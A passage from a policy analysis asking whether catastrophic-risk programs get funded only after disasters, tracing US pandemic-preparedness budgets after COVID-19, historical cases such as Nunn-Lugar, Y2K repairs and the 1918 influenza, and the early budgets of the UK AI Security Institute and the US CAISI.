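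The White House then used its regular budget request, in March 2022, to ask for $81.7 billion in mandatory funding over five years. A single law would have provided the money in advance, so agencies would not have had to compete for it in each year's appropriations. Project BioShield had received similar protection after the anthrax letters. Congress did not provide the money, and the White House cut its request to $20 billion for FY2024.

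| Date | Proposal | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years | Congress never funded it as a program |
| March 2022 | Mandatory funds in the FY2023 request | $81.7 billion over 5 years | not enacted |
| March 2023 | Mandatory funds in the FY2024 request | $20 billion | not enacted |
| March 2024 | Mandatory funds in the FY2025 request | $20 billion | not enacted |
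| July 2026 | HHS agencies' own estimate of need | $53.5 billion over 3 years | undecided in November 2026 |

By 2022 even money for the ongoing pandemic was hard to get. The administration asked for $22.5 billion that March for vaccines, tests and treatments. House leaders dropped a $15.6 billion version from a spending bill because members objected to paying for part of it with money already promised to their states.

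Congress passed some reforms in December 2022, including a permanent White House office for pandemic policy. The office cost little, and by mid-2025 it had almost no staff.

### Cancelled grants and vaccine contracts

Congress also took back some of the money it had provided. A 2023 deal to raise the debt limit rescinded an estimated $1.5 billion from CDC. In March 2024, Axios reported that the new spending bill would recover another $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary. It was unclear which activities would lose funds, but genomic sequencing and contact tracing were possible targets. The same bill gave BARDA an extra $65 million and the national stockpile an extra $15 million.

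The second Trump administration went further without waiting for Congress. In March 2025 HHS moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. A federal court blocked the cancellations in the states that had sued. By May 2026 HHS had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of those grants were unrelated to COVID-19.

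Vaccine development lost money too. In May 2025 HHS canceled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mainly for a vaccine against bird flu. In August it said it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, so developers can adapt them quickly to a new disease. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that they did not protect well against upper respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, pointing out that the vaccines had worked well against severe COVID-19.

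Ending an emergency program after the emergency can be sensible. A state does not need mass testing sites forever, and unspent money is an obvious thing to cut when Congress wants savings. But the bird flu vaccine was for a future pandemic, and laboratories can use sequencing to find new viruses as well as to track known ones.

### CDC and BARDA after the emergency

After COVID-19, CDC's core budget grew by about a fifth in two years, rising 9.0% in FY2022 and 11.2% in FY2023. It has hardly changed since, and Congress provided $9.23 billion for FY2026.

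Consumer prices rose by at least a fifth between FY2021 and FY2026, so the larger budget buys no more than the old one did. Within that budget, funding for public health preparedness and response fell from $938 million in FY2025 to $913 million in FY2026.

Congress's regular contributions to CDC's emergency reserve also shrank, from $50 million in FY2019 and $85 million in FY2020 to between $10 million and $35 million a year since then. Larger yearly contributions may have seemed unnecessary because Congress had added $600 million to the reserve in two COVID-19 emergency laws in 2020. The reserve still had $541 million available in March 2026, most of which seems to have come from those laws.

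BARDA did better. Its FY2026 budget was about $1.8 billion, which appears to include Project BioShield, a program BARDA manages. Together the two had about $1.3 billion in FY2020, so their funding grew by roughly a tenth after inflation.

But much of that budget is for anthrax, smallpox, nuclear accidents and other threats that have had their own funding for years. BARDA and outside groups estimate that it needs $775 million for its work on emerging infectious diseases, according to Reiling (2026), who works for a coalition that lobbies for global health research. BARDA has a division for these diseases but no dedicated, predictable funding for them. Most of the money for this work has come from emergency spending laws passed after outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

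In July 2026, HHS agencies published an estimate that BARDA would need $33.2 billion from FY2027 to FY2029, including $13.7 billion in the first year, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare for future emergencies* (2026). If BARDA's budget stayed at its FY2026 level, it would get $5.3 billion over those three years.

The estimate is part of the $66.9 billion that ASPR says HHS needs for medical countermeasures over five years. It is not a request from the President, whose budget has to balance these needs against others. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that it lacked a coherent plan. He worried that the agencies had not set clear priorities in case Congress gave them less, as it almost certainly will.

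### Why PAHPA lapsed

PAHPA's main authorities expired in 2023. The programs have continued because Congress has kept many of them going through temporary funding laws, and agencies can usually spend appropriated money even after a program's authorization expires. The lapse has made it harder for agencies and their suppliers to plan long term, and it has left the main preparedness law with few lessons from the pandemic.

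Congress had renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, and in 2023 a Senate committee again produced a fairly simple renewal. The two parties in the House could not agree. The American Hospital Association reported that a House committee passed its renewal bills along party lines, and that Democrats objected that the bills did nothing about drug shortages.

A compromise on PAHPA nearly passed in December 2024 as part of a large spending package. Congress removed it and many other provisions after President-elect Trump's advisers complained about the package's size and scope, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy, who writes for the association of state health officials, also blames the size of PAHPA itself and competition from other business in Congress.

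None of these accounts describes anyone in Congress campaigning against preparedness itself. The renewal failed because it became tied to other disputes, and no one with power considered it urgent enough to rescue. Because a program needs enough support at every stage of the legislative process, a dispute over another issue, such as drug prices, can stop it at any stage.

### Did the outbreaks of 2026 change anything in Congress?

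In July 2026 CIDRAP reported criticism of the government's cuts to preparedness amid a recent hantavirus outbreak and a continuing Ebola outbreak in Africa. Each could show whether a smaller outbreak can bring back some of the attention that COVID-19 had lost.

There are a few signs of an effect. On 24 November Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew PAHPA. In a press release from Trahan's office, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), Dunn listed new strains of Ebola first among his reasons, followed by a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. But Ebola gave them another argument for a bill they had already planned, since they were collecting suggestions for it in February and the renewal was three years overdue.

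The funding bills are mixed. The House committee's FY2027 bill would add $184 million to CDC's programs for readiness and emerging threats (Rock-Torcivia 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*) and raise funding for Project BioShield and the stockpile. But it would cut CDC as a whole by about $1 billion and take $237 million from a program that prepares hospitals for disasters. The President had asked for larger cuts to CDC.

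The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes the money for readiness programs as support for national security and border protection. The bill favors threat detection and stockpiles, which fit that purpose more easily than hospital planning does. These stated priorities explain the funding better than the outbreaks do, though the outbreaks may have helped.

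The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November. A companion bill on foreign aid would raise funding for the State Department's global health programs by 3%. According to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), all of the increase would go to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Funding for the other programs would stay flat, so the Ebola outbreak did not lead these senators to propose more for the State Department's work on epidemics.

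Neither bill was law by late November. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that follows health policy in Congress, expected a temporary funding law to delay the decision until early 2027, when Democrats would control the Senate. Congress also had not passed a large new emergency appropriation, but that is weaker evidence of indifference than it would have been in 2014, because CDC now has its reserve and can respond to a small outbreak without asking Congress.

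### Do voters reward preparedness?

One explanation for the cycle is that politicians gain votes by helping people after a disaster but not by protecting them beforehand. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined county records of natural disasters and federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 to see whether the President's party did better in counties that had received more money.

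The president's party did better in elections where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If they are right, voters encourage presidents to underspend on preparedness, even though it would help voters more than relief does.

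The study offers a plausible reason for the difference between the CARES Act and the White House's $65 billion plan. Millions of people received a relief payment and knew it came from the government, but if the plan had stopped an epidemic, most of them would never have known.

The finding may not apply to COVID-19. The study dealt with floods, storms and similar disasters, which hit some counties and spare others, whereas a pandemic vaccine protects the whole country. The government also spent far less on preparedness than on relief, so a small effect on votes would have been hard to detect. Nor does relief guarantee victory. President Trump signed the largest relief law in American history in March 2020 and lost the election that November, though much else influenced that vote.

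This explanation fits biodefense after 2001 less well. Voters had no more reason to notice a stockpiled anthrax vaccine than a plan for the next pandemic, but Congress paid for the vaccine year after year. One difference is that an enemy might have attacked again at any time, so officials could present the spending as part of a war. Another is that much of the money arrived while people were still afraid.

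### Was the crisis too long to focus attention?

DeLeo and colleagues looked for the answer in the pandemic itself, which fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event poorly, partly because it lasted so long and spread worldwide. Health officials also knew about it before the public did. China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the CDC had set up its emergency management structure by 7 January. Most Americans paid little attention until late February or March.

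COVID-19 still dominated politics as few sudden disasters have. For each additional 1.7 million cases worldwide, the study reports almost 70% more entries on emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and more than 300% more stories in the *New York Times*. These percentages may be too low, because the study reads the results of a logarithmic model as simple percentages. The usual conversion would put the increase in *Record* entries at about 100%. The estimates also use data from only nine months of the pandemic.

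Congress did respond to COVID-19, but it focused mostly on the immediate emergency. DeLeo and colleagues suggest sorting events by how quickly the harm builds up and how long it lasts. SARS, which spread quickly in 2003 and was mostly contained within months, resembled an ordinary disaster. Avian influenza built up slowly over several years without becoming a pandemic, so officials had time to prepare. The harm from COVID-19 built up quickly and lasted. This repeatedly created opportunities to pass new policy, but Congress used them for relief because people were still losing their jobs, falling ill and dying.

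The pandemic also made it harder for Congress to work on anything else. From March to June 2020, members mostly worked from home, and the House held only three series of votes, all on COVID-19. Committees postponed other business, and members had fewer informal meetings where they might have discussed long-term changes.

Writing early in 2021, DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform the public health system once the pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after 11 September. By late 2026 Congress had made some reforms, but nothing of that size. A long crisis may therefore not only delay the lessons but also leave the people who would have to act on them tired of the subject.

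### Polarization and fatigue

Unlike the anthrax letters, COVID-19 became a partisan issue. Americans' disagreements over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates affected how they saw the agencies in charge. More money for the CDC could look like a reward for saving lives or for abusing its power.

People who agree on the danger of another pandemic can still disagree about how to prepare for it. In a 2026 commentary, *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic*, Robert Moffit, a fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Robert Redfield, who led CDC at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, write that the country is "not much better prepared today than we were in 2019." They want stricter control of research that makes viruses more dangerous, a crash program for antiviral drugs, and a CDC that works only on infectious diseases. Trahan also wants to be ready for the next crisis,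 but her bill would support the existing federal programs for hospitals and local health departments.

People drew different lessons from COVID-19, as they did from the Columbine shooting. Someone who thinks the virus escaped from a laboratory will put research controls first, while someone who blames weak health departments will want to hire more staff. Even a proposal with support from both parties can stall. According to Moffit and Redfield, a bill to create an independent board to review risky virus research passed a Senate committee by 11 votes to 2 in 2025 but advanced no further.

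Polarization explains the failure of PAHPA's renewal better than it explains the failure of the $65 billion plan, which Democrats could have passed on their own. In 2021 they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, though they held the Senate only through the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. When the White House published the plan, the Delta variant was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. But Democrats chose to use their limited votes and money for other priorities. Some may have thought that the American Rescue Plan had already dealt with the pandemic.

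Fatigue kept growing, and by March 2024 Axios wrote that most of the country and much of Congress had moved on from pandemics. The cycle Downs described ends with this loss of interest. Unlike in his example, many people also remembered COVID-19 as a miserable time they preferred not to think about, which gave politicians another reason to avoid the subject.

Budget rules also favored emergency money. Congress can label money as an emergency expense and add it to the deficit, but a permanent increase has to compete with other programs every year. In 2023, the law that took back some of CDC's COVID-19 funds also limited total regular spending for the next two years. CDC's core budget stopped growing then, and the limits explain this more simply than a change in how Congress saw pandemics.

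### What lasted?

The emergency money produced benefits that the budget figures miss, most importantly experience with mRNA vaccines. Before 2020 no regulator had licensed one for general use. By the end of 2021 companies had factories and had made billions of doses, and regulators knew how to review the vaccines. The US government has since canceled contracts, which slows new uses of the technology, but the knowledge remains, and companies and other governments can continue the work.

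Some institutions have also survived. CDC has a regular budget line for public health infrastructure, which it did not have before the pandemic. Congress provided $360 million for it in FY2026, $10 million more than the year before. That is far less than the one-time grants, which average about $1 billion a year, but Congress has renewed it several times. In 2022 CDC also opened a center to forecast outbreaks, with initial funding from the American Rescue Plan.

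Murphy reports that Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, has noted the growth in public health infrastructure since COVID-19 but criticized the "boom and bust" funding. These views are compatible, because a country can be better at making vaccines than it was in 2019 and still be losing the local staff who would find the first cases and deliver the doses.

### The World Bank's Pandemic Fund

Other countries also spent more on the emergency than on preparedness. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international support to prepare for pandemics. That September the World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund to provide some of it. The fund's first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, totaled about $885 million, or roughly 4% of the estimated need for those two years.

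The fund's grants have attracted additional money from governments and development banks, so the 4% understates its effect. The fund also probably would not exist without COVID-19. But its donors include many countries with less polarized politics than the United States, and they too contributed much less than their own experts thought necessary, so American partisanship cannot be the whole explanation.

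### Applying the four tests

The emergency money easily passes three of the tests. It was approved after the pandemic began, nobody had planned to spend $4.6 trillion, and no other cause can explain it. It was never meant to pass the persistence test.

The timing of the lasting increases suggests that COVID-19 contributed to them. CDC's core budget began to rise in FY2022, the first budget that agencies could plan from the beginning with the pandemic in mind. Experts had been asking for more money since at least 2018, so the pandemic strengthened an existing case, much as the comet did for the asteroid search. But Democrats won control of the White House and the Senate in the 2020 elections and wanted to spend more on many domestic programs. They would probably have raised CDC's budget somewhat without a pandemic.

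The main weakness of the increases after COVID-19 is how little they lasted. After inflation, CDC's core budget was no larger in FY2026 than in FY2021. BARDA's was perhaps a tenth larger than before the pandemic, which is a real gain but much smaller than the more than eightfold increase in civilian biodefense funding after the 2001 anthrax letters. The difference is partly due to starting points, since civilian biodefense funding was tiny in 2001 and public health already had a budget of billions in 2019. But the increase after the letters was also larger in dollars. Congress raised annual civilian biodefense funding by about $5 billion within a few years, while the regular annual budgets of CDC and BARDA together have risen by about $2 billion since COVID-19, before adjusting for inflation.

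The next Congress will have to decide whether to replace the infrastructure grants before they run out in November 2027. The FY2028 budget is the critical one for that decision, and under the normal schedule agencies sent their plans for it to the White House in September 2026.

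## Do catastrophic-risk programs need a disaster to be funded?

The comet, the meteor, the anthrax letters and COVID-19 are familiar examples partly because programs or large sums of money followed them. People who wonder where a program came from look for a striking event and usually find one. Shocks that brought no funding rarely come up, and neither do programs that began without a shock. The four episodes are therefore weak evidence of how often shocks lead to funding, and they are no evidence of how often programs get funded without one.

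Suppose forty alarming events happened over a century and four of them led to new programs. A historian who studied only those four programs would find a shock behind each one and might conclude that shocks nearly always lead to funding, when the true rate would be 10%. If another twelve programs had begun without a shock, the historian would also miss those, even though there would be three times as many of them.

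Governments have funded some catastrophic-risk programs before a disaster. NASA's asteroid budget grew more than fivefold in the three years before the Chelyabinsk meteor, and the British government founded what is now its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 without an AI disaster. Three larger American programs also began before the disaster they were meant to prevent, though two of them followed smaller shocks.

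### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed, and within months the Soviet Union fell apart, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In November 1991 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Defense Department use $400 million of its FY1992 money to help destroy Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons and guard them until they were destroyed. The Senate vote was 86 to 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

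Supporters warned that someone could seize, steal or sell weapons if the system for guarding them broke down. Opponents called the program foreign aid and said it would free Soviet money for new weapons. Senator Joe Biden replied that the United States would be "assisting ourselves."

No stolen bomb had gone off before the program was funded, but the failed coup meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Without the coup and the collapse, Congress would hardly have paid to dismantle the weapons of its main rival. The case therefore shows that a frightening political event can be enough to get a program funded, but not that a forecast alone can.

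As with biodefense ten years later, the money came before a workable plan. The United States first had to negotiate an agreement with each of the four governments on the legal status of American staff and equipment. Several American agencies also had to agree on what to do, and Russia was secretive about its weapons. Many members of Congress had expected American officials to travel to the four countries and quickly make the weapons safe, but spending did not increase sharply until the mid-1990s.

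The program survived the delay. Congress provided $300 million to $400 million in Defense Department funds every year from FY1992 to FY1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Inflation reduced the value of that money, but from FY1997 the State and Energy Departments paid for their own parts of the work. Combined annual spending eventually reached about $1 billion, and the cumulative total had passed $13 billion by FY2012.

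The sense of crisis had faded by 1993, so fear of Soviet chaos cannot explain the next twenty years of funding. The Congressional Research Service describes a series of new reasons. Newspapers reported that Russian nuclear material was turning up on the black market in Western Europe, and in 1996 experts told Congress that terrorists might get weapons from poorly guarded Russian sites. New outbreaks similarly helped biodefense programs last.

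The September 11 attacks had an inconsistent effect on the program's funding. In early 2001 the Bush administration had cut the Defense Department's part of the program by nearly 10%. After the attacks it raised funding for FY2003 and FY2004, but it again cut that part by 10% in its FY2005 and FY2007 budgets. By then almost every specialist was describing the program as a defense against nuclear terrorism.

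### Repairing computers before 2000

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Engineers could see this fault by reading the code, without waiting for a failure.

The government still started late. A federal working group first met in late 1995, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996. In May 1997 only 21% of the most important systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%.

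Political pressure prompted some of the action that a disaster might have prompted. The House subcommittee graded each agency in public, and the Energy Department later said the grades got its senior managers' attention. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the repairs, and that October Congress appropriated $2.25 billion in emergency money for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for the Defense Department.

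The estimated cost of Y2K repairs grew as agencies looked more closely. In 1999 testimony to Congress, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* put the federal cost at $8.7 billion, up from $2.3 billion in February 1997. The government spent $8.5 billion over four years, and the country as a whole spent about $100 billion, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000). The emergency appropriations of October 1998 could have covered at most about 40% of the federal cost. Agencies must have found most of the rest in their regular budgets, and GAO told Congress that they had delayed other projects to do the repairs.

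New Year's Day could have been quiet because the repairs worked or because experts had exaggerated the danger. The errors that did occur suggest that at least some of the faults were real. One of the Defense Department's satellite intelligence systems failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, received at least 50,000 claims with dates of service in 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems. We can't tell from this how bad things would have been without any repairs.

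This is the clearest of the three cases of a government paying for protection because of a forecast. But the forecast was unusually good. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew the remedy, and an agency that did nothing would have been the first to suffer when its own computers failed. In its comments to GAO, the Office of Management and Budget called the date change a finite problem with a fixed deadline, much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. It added that the repairs had needed no long-term research. Planetary defense, biodefense and pandemic preparedness all lack such a deadline, and two of them depend on long-term research.

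The repairs also did not lead to a permanent program. GAO wanted Congress to consider appointing a chief information officer for the whole federal government to keep up the momentum, but the Office of Management and Budget opposed creating a new office. The Senate's special committee on the problem disbanded on 29 February 2000.

### The pandemic influenza plan of 2005

On 1 November 2005 the Bush administration asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, although none had started. Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). Most of the money went to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the largest part of the administration's request for the department was for vaccine factories in the United States.

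The idea was not new. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* dates the first American pandemic plan to 1978. In 1976, government advisers had recommended vaccinating the public after a new strain of swine influenza appeared in New Jersey. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, they thought a pandemic was possible and saw a rare chance to make vaccine before it arrived. The government went ahead, but the pandemic never came. This was another case of acting on a forecast, and it shows the political risk of doing so, because the people who recommend such a program may turn out to be wrong.

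At least three smaller shocks contributed to the 2005 plan. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed six people in Asia in 1997, and from 2004 it spread through Asia and then to Europe. In October 2004 a factory that supplied half of the country's injectable flu vaccine failed to deliver, causing a national shortage. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and made people doubt that the government could handle any large disaster.

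Funding rose with these events, but it had started rising before them. In February 2003, before the vaccine shortage and the hurricane, the administration asked for $100 million for pandemic vaccine supplies, and Congress provided half. The administration asked for $100 million again the next year. The vaccine shortage happened while Congress was working on that bill, and Congress provided the full amount. The administration requested billions only after the hurricane.

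| Fiscal year | HHS money for pandemic influenza ($ million) |
|---|---:|
| 2004 | 50 |
| 2005 | 182 |
| 2006 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | at least 100 |
| 2008 (request) | 1,192 |

The government acted before a pandemic, but it took bird flu, a vaccine shortage and a hurricane to turn a small program into a large one. This fits O'Donovan's point about several events adding up.

The increase was also mostly one-time money. Congress declined to fund the later years of the request in advance. In 2007 it put $625 million for pandemic influenza into a spending bill that also dealt with the war in Iraq, and President Bush vetoed the bill. Congress removed the influenza money from a second version before passing it. In November Bush vetoed the regular health appropriations for FY2008, which included $764 million for HHS's main pandemic influenza account. As with PAHPA's renewal in 2024, the money depended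 on disputes that had little to do with preparedness.

The main lasting results were BARDA and the wider mission that the 2006 law gave to programs designed for bioterrorism. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that this mission came without stable funding for routine public health.

### Shocks that left no program

The 1918 influenza killed at least 550,000 Americans. Congress responded quickly, giving the Public Health Service $1 million that autumn without a dissenting vote. Its members were in danger themselves, as they were during the anthrax attacks, and at one point so many representatives were ill that the House lacked a quorum. But when Surgeon General Rupert Blue asked for a permanent organization to deal with epidemics, Congress did not create one.

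People did campaign for more funding. Wynning History's *A matter of life and death* (2021) reprints a July 1919 editorial in which a Pennsylvania newspaper urged readers to write to Congress in support of a bill to spend $5 million on influenza research. The editorial complained that the country had spent more on studying hog diseases. Congress never provided the money.

There was no known remedy. Doctors did not know what caused the disease, and the newspaper itself assumed it was a bacterium. Scientists identified the virus only in the early 1930s. This ignorance was also a reason to fund research, which might have helped them find the virus sooner. But Congress had no vaccine to buy, and the public wanted to forget both the epidemic and the war. The National Institute of Health got its name from a 1930 law, but the Office of NIH History traces that law's origins to chemists who had worked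 on chemical weapons during the war.

An agency created after an epidemic could also be short-lived. Congress created a National Board of Health in 1879 after a major yellow fever outbreak, but the board had stopped operating by 1883 (Gray and Jenkins 2021). Anyone who looked only at the two years after the outbreak would count this as a success.

On 30 June 1908 an object from space, probably an asteroid, exploded over a remote part of Siberia near the Tunguska river. The blast was several times as powerful as the one over Chelyabinsk and flattened roughly 2,000 square kilometers of forest. Almost nobody lived there, and the first scientific expedition didn't reach the site until 1927. No government had an agency that could take up the problem, astronomers had no way to find such objects in advance, and hardly anyone was asking them to. Tunguska became useful to advocates of asteroid searches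 only decades later, when they had a workable search to propose.

The solar storm of 23 July 2012 illustrates a different kind of failure. The Sun threw out a huge cloud of magnetized gas that crossed the Earth's orbit and struck a NASA spacecraft. If the Sun had erupted about a week earlier, the cloud could have hit the Earth and damaged satellites and power grids. Agencies already forecast such storms, engineers knew some ways to protect electrical equipment, and specialists had warned of the danger for years.

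The 2012 solar storm mainly lacked attention. Nobody on Earth noticed any effect, and most press coverage came two years later. The White House published a solar storm strategy in 2015, but federal agencies had been working together on the subject since the 1990s, and it is hard to credit the 2012 storm with any lasting increase in funding.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside the four main episodes. The multiples compare spending with the budget before the event and do not adjust for inflation. For the comet, the earlier budget is the roughly $1 million NASA was spending on searches in 1995. An early rise may include money that officials planned before the event.

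| Case | Harm | Plan or program beforehand | Event to first new money | Early rise | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | none on Earth | detailed plan | almost 4 years | about 3 times | about 3 times |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | programs, no detailed plan | 3 months | 3.7 times (all agencies) | 5 times (all agencies), 14 times (civilian) |
| Chelyabinsk meteor, 2013 | more than 1,000 injured | program and plans | 11 months | 2 times | 3.7 times, or 1.7 without DART |
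| COVID-19, from 2019 | about 1.2 million US deaths | programs and plans | 2 months | about 8 times CDC's yearly core budget, mostly one-time | 1.2 times (CDC core budget) |
| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 | no weapons disaster | no detailed plan | 3 months, from existing defense funds | new program, $400 million | $300–400 million, plus other departments |
| Year-2000 repairs | none before the deadline | federal strategy by 1997 | emergency money 14 months before the deadline | $8.5 billion over 4 years | work finished |
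| Influenza plan, 2005 | bird flu deaths abroad | first plan in 1978 | about 6 years from the 1997 deaths | 31 times in FY2006 | no comparable figure; about half after one year |
| Influenza, 1918 | at least 550,000 US deaths | no remedy | weeks | $1 million, one-time | no program |
| Tunguska, 1908 | few people nearby | none | never | none | no program |
| Solar storm, 2012 | none on Earth | forecasting programs | none clearly linked | none clearly linked | none clearly linked |

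Governments sometimes pay for protection before a disaster. One clear example is enough to show this, however the cases were chosen, and the year-2000 repairs are one. Nunn-Lugar is another if only actual harm from the weapons counts as a disaster. The Option Space, a blog about AI and geopolitics, points out that countries also negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster had forced them to.

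Deadlier disasters don't reliably lead to larger lasting increases in funding. Of the two deadliest events in the table, COVID-19 led to a small lasting increase and the 1918 influenza led to none. The anthrax letters killed five people, yet civilian biodefense spending was fourteen times higher five years later. Biodefense's smaller starting budget explains only part of this difference.

Having a plan and an agency already in place seems to matter at least as much as a disaster. Neither existed at the time of Tunguska, and in 1918 the Public Health Service existed but had no remedy to offer. In the cases where money arrived within months, an existing department could take it and start spending, or at least negotiating. A detailed plan seems less important than an agency. The biodefense and Nunn-Lugar programs both got their money before anyone had worked out how to use it, and both wasted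 time or money as a result, but they lasted.

The comet fits this pattern poorly. The asteroid search had a detailed plan and an obvious agency to carry it out, but NASA did not want the job. An agency therefore has to be willing as well as able, and willingness is harder to judge in advance. NIAID, by contrast, wanted the biodefense money enough to accept a target that many experts thought unrealistic.

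The Option Space reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. Its post compares Three Mile Island, the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, ozone depletion, and COVID-19. Within five months of Chernobyl, countries agreed on two conventions on nuclear accidents. The post attributes this speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already employed technical experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and which included the Soviet Union as a member. The ozone treaty of 1987 came two years after scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica, but they had suggested the danger in 1974. By the time they discovered the hole, the United Nations had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases that caused the damage.

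Those cases support the importance of preparation, but one of the post's own comparisons limits that argument. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency was there to respond, but countries agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The agency's presence therefore cannot explain why the two accidents led to different responses. The post also lists clear responsibility, harm across borders and political agreement among its conditions, and Chernobyl's fallout had spread across Europe. It describes the list as a rough map of what might matter, and says its cases were chosen because they are well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI.

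The table has similar weaknesses. Ten cases chosen by hand can't show how often shocks lead to programs, and the three shocks without programs were included because little followed them. Several entries are also debatable. If bird flu counts as the disaster, the 2005 plan no longer belongs among the programs funded in advance, which leaves only the year-2000 repairs as a fairly pure case of acting on a forecast. Almost all of the spending is American, so a pattern specific to Congress could be mistaken for a general one. It is also easy to say afterwards that "a plan existed", because somebody has written a report on nearly every danger.

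A fairer test would choose the events by a rule before looking at what happened next. DeLeo and colleagues did roughly this for disease outbreaks, but they measured attention rather than spending. Researchers could track appropriations for five years after each of the same outbreaks and compare them with budgets in years when nothing had happened. This would give outbreaks that led to no new money the same weight as COVID-19.

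## What have AI's own shocks done to public AI safety budgets so far?

AI's first big political shock came on 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text and answers questions in ordinary language. Politicians and the public learned of it at about the same time, as Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event requires, but it fits the rest of the definition less well. It did no obvious harm to any particular community, and while some people saw it as a sign of greater harm to come, others saw a useful tool for tasks such as writing emails.

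### Two institutes founded after ChatGPT

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large AI models behind such programs. The government also wanted Britain to build its own AI capabilities, so not all of the money should be counted as safety spending. Over the following months the taskforce came to focus on testing models for dangerous abilities. That November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the institute now called UK AISI.

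The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute had no power to regulate, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

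Congress first funded the US institute, now called CAISI, in March 2024, more than fifteen months after ChatGPT's release. The institute received $10 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The FY2026 figure was a ceiling. That year's agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, which is about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget.

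The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted both institutes, but other causes are possible. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the country to be a leader in technology. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Both probably got as much attention as they did because millions of people had already tried ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

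Both institutes have since survived a change of party in government. It is too early to apply the five-year test of persistence, but their budgets have already diverged.

### Does Britain spend six times as much, or eight?

Published comparisons of UK AISI's and CAISI's budgets disagree. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) puts it at about eight times.

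The estimates probably differ because Transformer and the Associated Press count CAISI's money differently. Transformer counts about $15 million for the year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the two comparisons imply that UK AISI has $80–90 million a year, or roughly £60–70 million.

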